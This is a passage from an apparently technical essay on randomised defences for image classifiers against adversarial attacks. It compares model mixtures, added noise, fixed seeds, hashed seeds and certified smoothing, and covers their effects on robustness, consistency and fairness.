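Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that averaging the models' gradients weakened the attack. Suppose model 1 fails when the attacker moves the image to the left and model 2 fails when the attacker moves it upwards. The averaged gradient points up and to the left, and a step of the permitted length in that direction may fool neither model. For linear models, they prove that each step of the averaged attack equals a step of ordinary PGD against some other classifier, which need not be in the mixture. One symptom is that the mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%, when the attack was repeated from ten random starting points, even though this normally makes an attack stronger.

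Their own attack, ARC, takes the models one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each model, it finds the shortest step across the decision boundary, adds it to the perturbation built so far, and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the change unless the mixture's expected accuracy goes up. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for two-model mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' recipe. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

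| Dataset | One adversarially trained model | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the mixtures are more vulnerable than the single model. However, the first column comes from PGD, and ARC might have done better than PGD against the single model as well. Their test of ARC against mixtures with different weights is a fairer comparison. Robust accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the adversarially trained model, so it was best not to randomise.

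In fact, simple arithmetic rules out the original figure of 0.55. An attacker could fool the first network, which had a weight of 0.8, on 58% of the images. The second network had no adversarial training, and an attacker can fool such a network on practically every image. Someone who aims at the first network wherever that works, and at the second everywhere else, succeeds with probability

0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55

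The mixture's true robust accuracy therefore cannot have been above about 45%, even if no perturbation ever fooled both networks at once.

### When mixing does help

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when two models gain from mixing. Let η₁ and η₂ be their separate risks, and let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model but not both with one perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if

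P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mixture then chooses each model with equal probability and has a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better model. For example, if two models each fail on 50% of inputs and P = 10%, their mixture fails on 45%. If the second model failed on 65% instead, the same P would be too small for mixing to help.

With two models, then, the best design is either to pick each with equal probability or to always use the same one. Weights such as 0.9 and 0.1, which would limit the disagreement rate to 18% on inputs where the models differ, are never uniquely the best. A defender who wants the full benefit has to accept a 50% disagreement rate on those inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large P is hard to achieve in practice, because perturbations made for one network often fool another.

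Larger pools can do better, but a mixture of M equally vulnerable models can reduce their risk by at most a factor of M. A mixture is never worse than its worst member, whereas an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag also designed BARRE, a method that trains each new network on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture so far. Five small networks trained this way had a robust accuracy of 47.4% on CIFAR-10 under ARC, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Drawing at random from five separately adversarially trained networks already gave 45.8%.

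These gains are more credible because they were measured with a much stronger test than the one that overstated the earlier mixture's robustness. But a deterministic ensemble is about as robust. With four networks, BARRE scored 46.4%, and an ensemble that averaged or otherwise combined the outputs of all four scored 46.3%. The randomised version's practical advantage is that it needs a quarter of the computation per prediction, since it runs only the network it draws. In exchange, the operator gives up repeat consistency, because the answer depends on which network is drawn.

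### What a deterministic classifier can match

Suppose the bagel example has a third model, and an attacker can fool any one of the three but never two at once. A random draw is then wrong a third of the time, while a majority vote is always right and gives the same answer on every run.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two classes. A randomised classifier answers "class 1" on input x with some probability h(x). Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" exactly when h(x) > t. They show that for at least one t, this threshold classifier has no higher risk than the randomised one.

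To see why, note that a defender can run the randomised classifier by drawing t uniformly at random and applying the threshold rule. Knowing t would normally help an attacker. With two classes, however, the attacker always has the same task, which is to push h(x) as far as possible towards the wrong class, and the same perturbation does this best for every t. The randomised classifier's risk is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, and at least one of them must be no worse than the average. (The equality holds for mixtures of finitely many models and for ordinary noise. In general, the average of the threshold risks is at most the randomised risk, which is all the theorem needs.)

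The deterministic classifier comes from a larger class than the models in the mixture. For a mixture of models, it is a weighted vote with some threshold. With two equally weighted models, the only rules to consider are answering "class 1" if either model does, or only if both do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which no linear classifier achieves a risk below 1/3, while a fair-coin mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. By the theorem, one of the two voting rules must have a risk of 1/4 or less, but that rule is not linear. A defender restricted to linear classifiers therefore gains from randomness, but wouldn't need it if they could combine those classifiers by voting.

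For a defence that adds noise to the input and makes a single pass, the matching classifier is a smoothed classifier with threshold t. This supports averaging, but the right threshold may not be the one half used in standard smoothing, so the theorem does not show that the usual smoothed classifier is at least as robust as a single noisy pass. The defender also still has to estimate h(x) by sampling, which brings back the extra computation and borderline votes of PREDICT.

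The theorem fails with three or more classes, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues already noted in 2023, citing a toy example. Suppose, for example, that photographs of a bagel, a piano and a turtle are equally common and lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.55. The attacker can reach a common image from any two corners, but no image is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared image a single label, so it can fully protect only one of the photographs, and its robust accuracy is 1/3. A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin between the two possible labels on each shared image. It then classifies every photograph correctly at least half the time under attack, which raises robust accuracy to 1/2.

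The triangle cannot arise with two classes, because two of the three photographs would share a label and so would not conflict. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such conflicts in data made up of discrete points. They identify three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct several distributions where it significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk.

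This reopens a question that the binary theorem seemed to have settled. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet a thousand, so the two-class result is not a reason to dismiss randomness there. But the 2025 examples are constructed, and they show only that an advantage is possible. The triangle also shows the loss of consistency. The classifier can label the original photographs the same way every time, but on the shared images, which an attacker would submit, it has to give conflicting answers in half of all pairs of runs.

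### Noise against query attacks

The attacker discussed so far knows the models. A black-box attacker can only query them and relies on small differences between the answers, which noise can hide. Square Attack, a strong black-box method, tries a random change to the image, checks whether the gap between the two highest scores has narrowed, and keeps the change if it has. If the defence adds fresh noise to each query, some of these comparisons will be wrong, so the attacker will sometimes keep a change that didn't narrow the gap or discard one that did.

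Random noise can greatly reduce an attack's success. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that Square Attack, with 2,500 queries, reduced an undefended ImageNet model's accuracy to 1.6% on images it had originally classified correctly. Adding slight noise to the input (a standard deviation of 0.01) raised accuracy under attack to 46.4%. The noise made repeated predictions only modestly less consistent. Without any attack, the noisy model still labelled 97.4% of the images correctly. Two runs on the same image can differ only if at least one is wrong, so the average disagreement rate was at most about 5%.

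Some defences randomise only the scores, without changing the predicted label. Random logit scaling, for example, multiplies all the scores by the same random factor. Repeated queries on the same input therefore return the same label but a different confidence figure each time, so the inconsistency affects only users who rely on that figure.

An attacker can remove much of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the results. Averaging n answers divides the noise by the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs without making the attack impossible, which may be enough for a service that limits or charges for queries.

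In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender should mislead the attacker deterministically instead. Their method keeps the predicted label but alters the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. Repeating a query returns the same misleading answer, so the attacker can't average out the distortion. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget, Square Attack succeeded on 99% of images without a defence, 81% with input noise, 47% with random logit scaling and 31% with the deterministic method.

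The comparison was closer on ImageNet with a vision transformer. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack succeeded 10% of the time against random scaling and 12% against the deterministic method. When the attacker averaged over ten draws, the rates were 36% for random scaling and 24% for the deterministic method, though another adaptive attack reached 30% against the deterministic method. The deterministic method also distorts the probabilities more. The total change across all classes averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling.

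Fu and colleagues tested a deterministic and a randomised version of Dashed Line Defense, which changes the reported gap between the two highest scores. It divides the range of possible gaps into intervals and gives each interval two branches. On the upper branch, the reported gap narrows as the true gap narrows. On the lower branch it widens, so an attacker there mistakes every real improvement for a setback and gets stuck. The deterministic version, which is the standard one, chooses the branch from the true gap using a fixed pattern of narrow bands. The randomised version chooses the branch at random for each query.

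In the randomised version, suppose the intervals have length τ, one step of the attack changes the true gap by less than s, and the upper branch has probability p. The standard attack then provably succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, s = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is less than one in 2,000. But the standard attack never submits the same image twice. An attacker who knows the defence can repeat a query until two different values appear. The larger value must come from the upper branch, which the attacker can then follow down. Fu and colleagues say that seeing both values takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct figure is three, because the first query gives one value and seeing the other takes two more on average.

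They therefore made the deterministic version their default and added that inconsistent outputs for the same input are "generally undesirable". In their tests, this barely reduced robustness. Under the most effective of four attack strategies, the same ImageNet model kept 60.9% accuracy with the deterministic version and 61.3% with the randomised one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a single trial on 1,000 images. None of the four strategies involved repeating a query, which is where the deterministic version has the advantage. Neither version defends against attackers who see only labels, because both leave the label unchanged. Input noise can affect those attacks, but only by sometimes giving the same image different labels on different runs.

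## The case for fixing the random numbers

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the seed of a randomised defence wherever the attacker may know the model, so that repeated queries get the same answer. They argue that fresh randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying, and that most of the robustness credited to it remains when the seed is fixed.

### An attacker who simply asks again

In the attack that Lucas and colleagues describe, the attacker submits the same input repeatedly until the system misclassifies it. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the predicted label, and the attack makes sense wherever many queries are easy to make and one success is enough. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta had already given an example in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), where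 a randomised spam filter rejects a message 99% of the time and a spammer gets some copies through by sending hundreds.

If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the system is right on all N runs with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is about 0.37, so the probability that at least one of 100 copies passes the filter is about 63%.

A fixed-seed version is right on all N attempts at the same input or on none. Before the defender draws the seed, the chance that it will be right on a given input is p, the same as for one random run. Averaged over inputs and seeds, its accuracy is therefore E[p] however many times the attacker tries, while the random version's accuracy falls to E[p^N]. Lucas and colleagues wrongly write the inequality as if it held for every input. If the seed is a bad one for a message, the fixed filter lets that message through every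 time, whereas the random filter would have had a 37% chance of stopping all 100 copies.

To measure the effect on smoothing, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups of n, and took the most common class in each group as the prediction from one run. They had not altered the images, so the attacker could only submit the same image repeatedly. The fixed-seed version made one prediction per image for each n. The random version's accuracy fell with every further attempt and dropped below the fixed version's at every n, including n = 100, the number of copies Cohen and colleagues had used.

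However, this was a plain vote without abstention. On the borderline image with a vote share of 55%, such a vote over 100 copies is wrong 13% of the time, so ten attempts produce at least one wrong answer about 75% of the time. PREDICT with α = 0.001 would return the wrong class on that image less than once in 100,000 runs. The chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a thousand attempts would be below 1%, although PREDICT would abstain on nearly all of them. Repetition is therefore a serious threat to defences that make a single noisy pass, but a much smaller one to a smoothed system that abstains.

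The argument also assumes that the attacker wants one particular input to succeed, but spammers rarely care which version of a message arrives. Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer could still beat a deterministic filter by sending many variants of a message that differ only in whitespace. Whether this attack works depends on how the defender removes the randomness.

### The same defences with a fixed seed

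If these defences worked by being unpredictable, they should fail against a white-box attacker who knows which random numbers they will use. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by running PGD against random and fixed versions of three defences. For each defence, they used the published code and the PGD implementation its designers had used.

For smoothing, the random and fixed versions reached the same robust accuracy at about five noisy copies per prediction. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing resists the attack because it combines predictions from several points around the input, and that a fixed set of points works equally well.

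Their second test used an energy-based model, a network that classifies images and also scores how typical an image is of the training data. The defence adds random noise to the input, then adjusts the image to improve its score, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. It can run several of these processes in parallel and combine the results. With one, two or five processes, the fixed and random versions were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested.

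DiffPure, the diffusion-based defence, gave a less tidy result. Lucas and colleagues also built intermediate versions that cycle through a short list of seeds.

| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
| Two seeds in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh noise for every prediction | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues point out that the version with one fixed seed keeps 76% of the original robustness (67 points out of 88), and they credit most of the protection to the denoising. But 21 points is a large loss, and only this version always gives the same answer. Three seeds were enough to match the accuracy of the fully random version, but a system that cycles through three seeds can return three different answers to the same query.

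A weak attack on the random version seems more likely than real protection to explain most of the missing 21 points. An attacker who faces two known noise patterns can average the gradients over both by doing twice the computation, so it is hard to see how a second pattern could add 16 points of real robustness. DiffPure also scored much lower in later evaluations with stronger attacks than its designers had reported.

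Lucas and colleagues limit their advice to white-box settings and accept that randomness can hinder black-box attacks.

### Testing a defence by brute force

A fixed seed also makes a defence easier to evaluate. With fresh noise, an evaluator can't quickly check whether the gradients are smooth. The noise also weakens the black-box attacks that evaluators use to detect misleading gradients. Each new kind of randomness also tends to need a custom attack.

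Lucas and colleagues propose a check called Subspace Grid-sweep, which works on deterministic systems:

1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images.
2. Lay a grid along these directions around the original image, within the attacker's budget. They used 1,001 points for one direction and 9 per axis for six, or up to 531,441 points.
3. Classify every point on the grid, and the same number of random points between them.
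4. Run PGD along the same directions and compare what it finds.

If the grid reveals adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are misleading the attack, and the defence is probably weaker than its robust accuracy suggests.

They tried the check on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Other researchers had already broken this defence. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the methods found an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

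| Search method | Undefended model | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

With six directions, the gap on the defended model was wider. The grid found every vulnerable image, while PGD with 20 starts found 83% of them. The defence had only made the adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients.

On a randomised system, a wrong answer at a grid point might be due to chance, so the evaluator would have to query each of half a million points many times. Even on a deterministic system, the method searches at most six of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Finding no adversarial examples on the grid is therefore poor evidence of robustness, but if the grid search beats PGD, that is good evidence that the PGD result is worthless. Lucas and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a randomised defence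 to evaluate a deterministic version too.

### Why a known seed voids the certificate

Lucas and colleagues concede that smoothing's statistical certificate no longer holds if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it.

PREDICT and CERTIFY treat the noisy copies as a random sample, and their error rate of α is valid only if the choice of input doesn't depend on the noise. An attacker who knows the 100 noise vectors in advance can look for an image on which those vectors give a misleading count. The radius formula still holds for the idealised smoothed classifier, but the deployed classifier is now a vote over 100 specific copies, and it can be wrong inside the radius.

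In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, an attacker who knew the noise did essentially no better than one who didn't, provided the system used at least five copies. They find this surprising and leave it for future work. The result is weak evidence of safety because they tried only PGD, and a certificate is supposed to cover every possible attack.

### How many noise vectors are enough

A guarantee is still possible if the defender fixes enough sets of random numbers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any randomised classifier. The defender draws t sets of random numbers once, runs the classifier on every input with each set, and returns the majority answer.

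Suppose that for a given photograph, whatever the attacker does within the budget, a single random run is wrong with probability below ½ − η. On any one perturbed image, the probability that most of the t draws are wrong shrinks exponentially as t grows. Pixel values are discrete, so the attacker can choose from only a finite number of images, |A|. With enough draws, it becomes unlikely that even one of these images has a wrong majority. Ahmadi and colleagues show that

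t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

draws suffice. With probability at least 1 − δ over the defender's draws, the fixed vote then fails on at most a share δ of inputs, plus those where an attacker could already push the error rate of a random run to ½ − η or more. The theorem covers every image in A at once, so the attacker may know all the random numbers.

The required number is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels allows up to 17 settings of each, so |A| can be as high as 17^3072, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. For η = 0.1, the formula requires about 87 million passes per prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sharper bound, reduces this to about 440,000, which is still more than four times the sample that CERTIFY uses. So a known set of noise vectors can be safe in principle, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the hundred or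 so that an operator can run in practice. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for certificates, where the defender reports the median of the radii from t fixed draws.

Their experiment used far fewer draws. They started from an existing defence that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random ones and redraws them for each prediction. They instead fixed eleven sets of random filters, trained a separate network for each, and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, this vote had a robust accuracy of 63.0% under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. Its ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher, at 86.0% compared with 85.8%.

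Fixing the draws evidently did no harm here, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing them, because each of the eleven networks could also adapt to its own filters during training. The attacks may also have been weak. Both systems scored higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, even though AutoAttack is a suite of attacks that is normally stronger.

### Enumerating every noise value

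Sampling becomes unnecessary if the noise can take few enough values to try them all. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) presents such a scheme for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

Their method replaces each pixel value using a random split point s, rather than adding noise to it. It draws s from between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise and must be at least 0.5 in the version described here. If s is below 1, it divides the range of pixel values (0 to 1) into two parts, and the method replaces the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If s is above 1, the value becomes 0.5 and carries no information.

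An attacker who changes a pixel value by δ_i alters what the base classifier receives only if the split point lands between the old value and the new one. The probability of that is |δ_i|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities for all pixels gives an upper limit on the chance that the base classifier receives anything different at all:

‖δ‖₁/(2λ)

No class's vote share can change by more than this. If the top class leads the runner-up by a gap d, it stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than λd. With λ = 6.06, the largest value in the paper's experiments, vote shares of 80% and 10% give a radius of about 4.2.

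This argument works even if the split points depend on one another, so the system can draw one random number and add a stored offset to it to get each pixel's split point. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so this number has only 2λ × 255 relevant values, about 3,100 at the highest noise level. The system runs the base classifier once for each value and obtains the exact vote shares. The certificate therefore has no failure probability, and a second run returns the same class and radius.

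The scheme also certified more images than random sampling, and did so faster. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 36% of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, which allows an attacker to switch four colour values from zero to full brightness. The best earlier method, which used 100,000 random samples, certified 27%. The gain came mainly from removing sampling error at moderate noise, and from the new type of noise, which is easier for the base classifier to handle, at high noise. At the highest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

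The same trick fails for noise that the system adds to the pixels. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample in which two pixels receive identical noise and the base classifier returns class A if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels out in the difference, so changing the pixels from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an ℓ1 distance of 0.4, reduces A's vote share from 100% to zero. Independent noise of the same size would limit the drop to 40 percentage points. Added noise therefore has to be independent for each pixel, which makes the number of noise combinations grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Levine and Feizi left open whether splitting noise could be extended to other distances, including the ℓ2 distance used in standard smoothing.

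### A seed computed from the input

The defender can also compute the seed from the input, using a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any data into a random-looking number) and, optionally, a secret key. A repeated query then produces the same noise and the same answer, while different images get unrelated noise.

This stops the attacker from getting a new draw by resubmitting the identical file, but changing one pixel by one brightness level is enough to get one. The p^N calculation then applies again almost unchanged, since so small an edit hardly affects p. Cotter and colleagues' spammer does the same thing by altering the whitespace. An attacker who has the key, or faces an unkeyed hash, can compute the noise for thousands of variants offline and submit only one that is certain to work.

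Unlike a known global seed, a key that stays secret makes the noise for each new input unpredictable, so PREDICT keeps its error rate of α on each input.

The anti-copying defence in *ADS-C* normally distorts the reported probabilities without changing the predicted class. An optional setting also allows it to change the class for a random selection of inputs, so that attackers can't be sure which labels are genuine. Whether an input is selected is fixed, so attackers can't average out the randomness by repeating a query. In one configuration on CIFAR-100, this setting lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6.4 points.

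A related method assigns random choices to regions instead of single inputs. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) study learning when an attacker has corrupted a share η of the data. A randomised classifier can reduce its error rate to about η, while in some cases no deterministic one can do better than 2η. For several common data distributions, they remove the randomness by dividing the input space into many small regions and permanently assigning each a randomly drawn classifier. The same point then always gets the same label, and the error rate stays within ε of η.

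That guarantee concerns average error, but the construction would be a poor defence against adversarial examples. With Gaussian data and ε = δ = 0.05, the regions are slices about 0.0003 wide along the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1. A tiny change to that coordinate moves the input into another slice, whose classifier was drawn independently.

All of these schemes always give the same prediction when an input is repeated, so in practice they differ in how they treat nearby inputs and in what an attacker who knows the scheme can do.

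| Scheme | Nearby input | What an attacker who knows the scheme gains |
|---|---|---|
| One global seed, few noisy copies | Same noise, so usually the same answer | With the seed, an ordinary deterministic model to attack, without a certificate |
| Large fixed set of noise vectors | Same noise, so usually the same answer | Nothing beyond what already works against fresh noise, if the set is as large as the theorem requires |
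| Secret seed computed from the input | New noise, as if the system had run again | Unlimited new attempts through tiny changes; with the key, an offline search for a change that works |
| Enumeration of all noise values | Same answer anywhere within the certified radius | Nothing within that radius |

### Similar people, opposite decisions

Seeds computed from the input cause a different problem when a classifier makes decisions about people. Randomised classifiers are common for such decisions because the algorithms that can provably satisfy complicated fairness constraints usually return a random mixture of models. Cotter and colleagues wanted to make these classifiers deterministic while preserving overall statistics such as each group's approval rate.

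Let f(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier approves applicant x. The usual way to make this classifier deterministic is to approve everyone with f(x) above one half. If f(x) is 0.51 for all applicants, this rule approves all of them instead of 51%. Cotter and colleagues instead hash each applicant's data to a number between 0 and 1 and approve the applicant if f(x) is at least that number. In this example, hashing approves about 51% of applicants, and each applicant always gets the same decision. On a dataset of law students, the one-half rule shifted the quantity the classifier was trained to maximise by 0.099 on test data, while hashing shifted it by 0.001.

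They also prove a limit that applies to every method of this kind. If 30% of queries are the same input, with f(x) = 0.5, a deterministic rule has to approve all of them or none, so some statistic will be off by at least 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. Hashing therefore works well only when no single input is very common.

Two applicants whose data differ in one trivial detail might have approval probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501. Their hashes are unrelated, so about half of all possible hash functions permanently approve one and reject the other. Wu, Chen and Liu prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) that this can happen to every pair in a dataset at once, even when the original classifier gives similar people nearly equal probabilities. In such a dataset, hashing treats similar people almost as inconsistently as separate coin tosses would.

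The original classifier also tosses a separate coin for each person, so it would give these two applicants opposite decisions about half the time. Wu and colleagues count it as fair because they judge it by its probabilities, whereas they judge a deterministic classifier by its decisions. The difference that matters to an applicant is that the original classifier could decide a second application differently, while a fixed hash would repeat its first decision. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the mechanism, and a fixed hash could be presented as a lottery held once. But it is harder to defend to a rejected applicant when a nearly identical applicant was approved and always will be.

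The operator can avoid the problem with a simpler method, which is to draw one random threshold r and approve everyone whose f(x) is at least r. The two applicants then get opposite decisions only if r falls between 0.500 and 0.501, which has a probability of 0.1%. Wu and colleagues prove that no method preserves this kind of fairness better. Some close pairs will still get opposite decisions, because any deterministic rule that doesn't treat everyone alike has a boundary between approval and rejection.

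The drawback of a single threshold is that every applicant's result depends on the same draw. If 1,000 applicants each have an approval probability of 0.5, a single threshold approves all of them or none, while hashing approves about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16.

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that uses locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar inputs in the same bucket. Everyone in a bucket shares a threshold, which is chosen independently for each bucket. Relative to a single threshold for everyone, this raises two people's chance of opposite decisions by at most about half the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two applicants at a distance of 0.02 whose approval probabilities differ by 0.001 would have about a 1.1% chance of opposite decisions, compared with 50% under ordinary hashing and 0.1% under a single threshold.

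The method also gives some protection against people who adjust their data to get a better decision, since a small adjustment will usually leave them in the same bucket. The operator has to choose a measure of distance that reflects which differences between people should count. In a defence against adversarial examples, the operator would also have to estimate f(x) from noisy copies and decide whether to make new copies each time or keep them fixed.

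## Whether the protection comes from the instability

If a defence works only because its answers vary, making them consistent removes the protection. Gao and colleagues argue that defences that randomly transform an image before classifying it broadly work this way. The best test case is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Reusing one random draw that the attacker knows removes most of this defence's protection, but averaging over many draws seems to keep most of it.

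### Attacks that skip the averaging

Attackers normally use EOT against a randomised defence, averaging gradients over many draws at each step. To test whether this averaging is necessary, Gao and colleagues reran published EOT attacks with a single draw per step, adjusting only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The table gives the number of gradients each attack computed per image and how often it succeeded.

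| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Noise-based detection of adversarial examples | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Each step of PGD uses a new draw, so an attack with 200 small steps already combines gradients from 200 draws. The image changes so little between steps that the sum of these gradients behaves much like an average. In another test, the defence rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, the attack always succeeded, whether it took 50 steps with one draw each or ten steps with five draws each.

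EOT helps when the noise is heavy. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier protected by Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, trying to force a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per image, they succeeded on 40.3% of images using ten draws per step and on 34.8% using one.

Randomness therefore gave the defences in the table almost no protection against an attacker who knows the model. An operator worried only about such attackers would lose little by removing the randomness.

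### Robustness against invariance

Heavier randomness makes the images harder to classify, so defenders usually train the base classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation t if the transformation never changes its answer:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every random draw

A transformation gives no protection to a perfectly invariant classifier, because an attacker can ignore the transformation. Training on transformed images makes a classifier more invariant. Gao and colleagues prove, for a simple one-dimensional problem, that the robustness a defence provides strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant. In their setting, the classifier becomes more invariant by moving its decision boundary to fit the noise and by voting over more draws.

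In their problem, each input is a single number. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. The undefended classifier puts the boundary at 0, and the attacker can move an input by up to ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The noise therefore shifts inputs to the right by 1 on average, so the old boundary is wrong until training moves it to 1.

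Robust accuracy here is the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under attack. Write Φ′(z) for Φ(z/√(1 + σ²)), which accounts for the extra spread from the noise. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

- Noise with the old boundary: (Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε)) / (Φ′(0) + Φ′(2)) = (0.362 + 0.856) / (0.500 + 0.921) ≈ 0.86
- Noise with the boundary moved: Φ′(1 − ε) / Φ′(1) = 0.638 / 0.760 ≈ 0.84
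- A majority vote over very many draws: Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) = 0.691 / 0.841 ≈ 0.82

The last figure is the same as for the undefended classifier, because voting cancels the noise completely. Robust accuracy falls at each stage, as the theorem requires. By the same formulas, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right rises.

| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
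|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, old boundary | 71% | 61% | 0.86 |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Majority vote, or no defence | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |

The noise doesn't protect any inputs in this example. It makes the classifier wrong on many borderline inputs before the attack begins, and robust accuracy is then measured only on the remaining inputs, which are easier to defend. Gao and colleagues say that the apparent robustness of these defences results from the errors they introduce. A user who wants correct answers under attack should prefer the vote.

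The formulas also assume that the system uses the same random draw for the attacked input as for the original, whereas a real system would make a new draw. With independent draws, robust accuracy is 0.75 with the old boundary, 0.72 with the moved boundary and still 0.82 with the vote. Training on the noise still lowers robust accuracy slightly, but voting now raises it. Even in this example, then, the claimed trade-off between robustness and consistent answers depends on whether the draws are assumed to be shared or independent.

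### Why a vote can change the classifier

Voting restores the undefended classifier here because the boundary is a single point and the remaining noise is symmetric. An input to the right of the boundary stays on the right in more than half of the draws, however close it is. The same is true in higher dimensions if the boundary is flat.

A more complicated boundary behaves differently. Suppose a classifier answers "bagel" for every number above 0, except in a narrow strip from 1.0 to 1.1, where it answers "piano". An attacker who starts at 0.95 can change the answer by moving the input only 0.05. If the classifier instead takes a vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added (σ = 0.25), about 15% of the copies of 0.95 land in the strip, and "bagel" wins with 85% of the votes. Even at the middle of the strip, "bagel" gets 84%. The vote removes the strip, and the smoothing theorem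 certifies a radius of about 0.26 around 0.95.

Voting helps if adversarial examples lie in small pockets like this one, which random noise rarely hits, but it does harm if the pocket belongs to a real class, because the vote then overrules correct answers. Either way, the effect comes from combining many draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, noting that a classifier may be very sensitive to small changes under any one draw even if its average over draws is not.

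In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers, but they too make an exception for randomised smoothing, which they say can still certify predictions.

### Training on the noise

Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off on photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took a network with 96.9% accuracy, protected it with random transformations or Gaussian noise, and attacked it before and after training it on the transformed images. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels.

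With up to six of BaRT's transformations, training raised the network's accuracy on clean images above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, forcing the network to predict a chosen label was nearly impossible before training and much easier afterwards.

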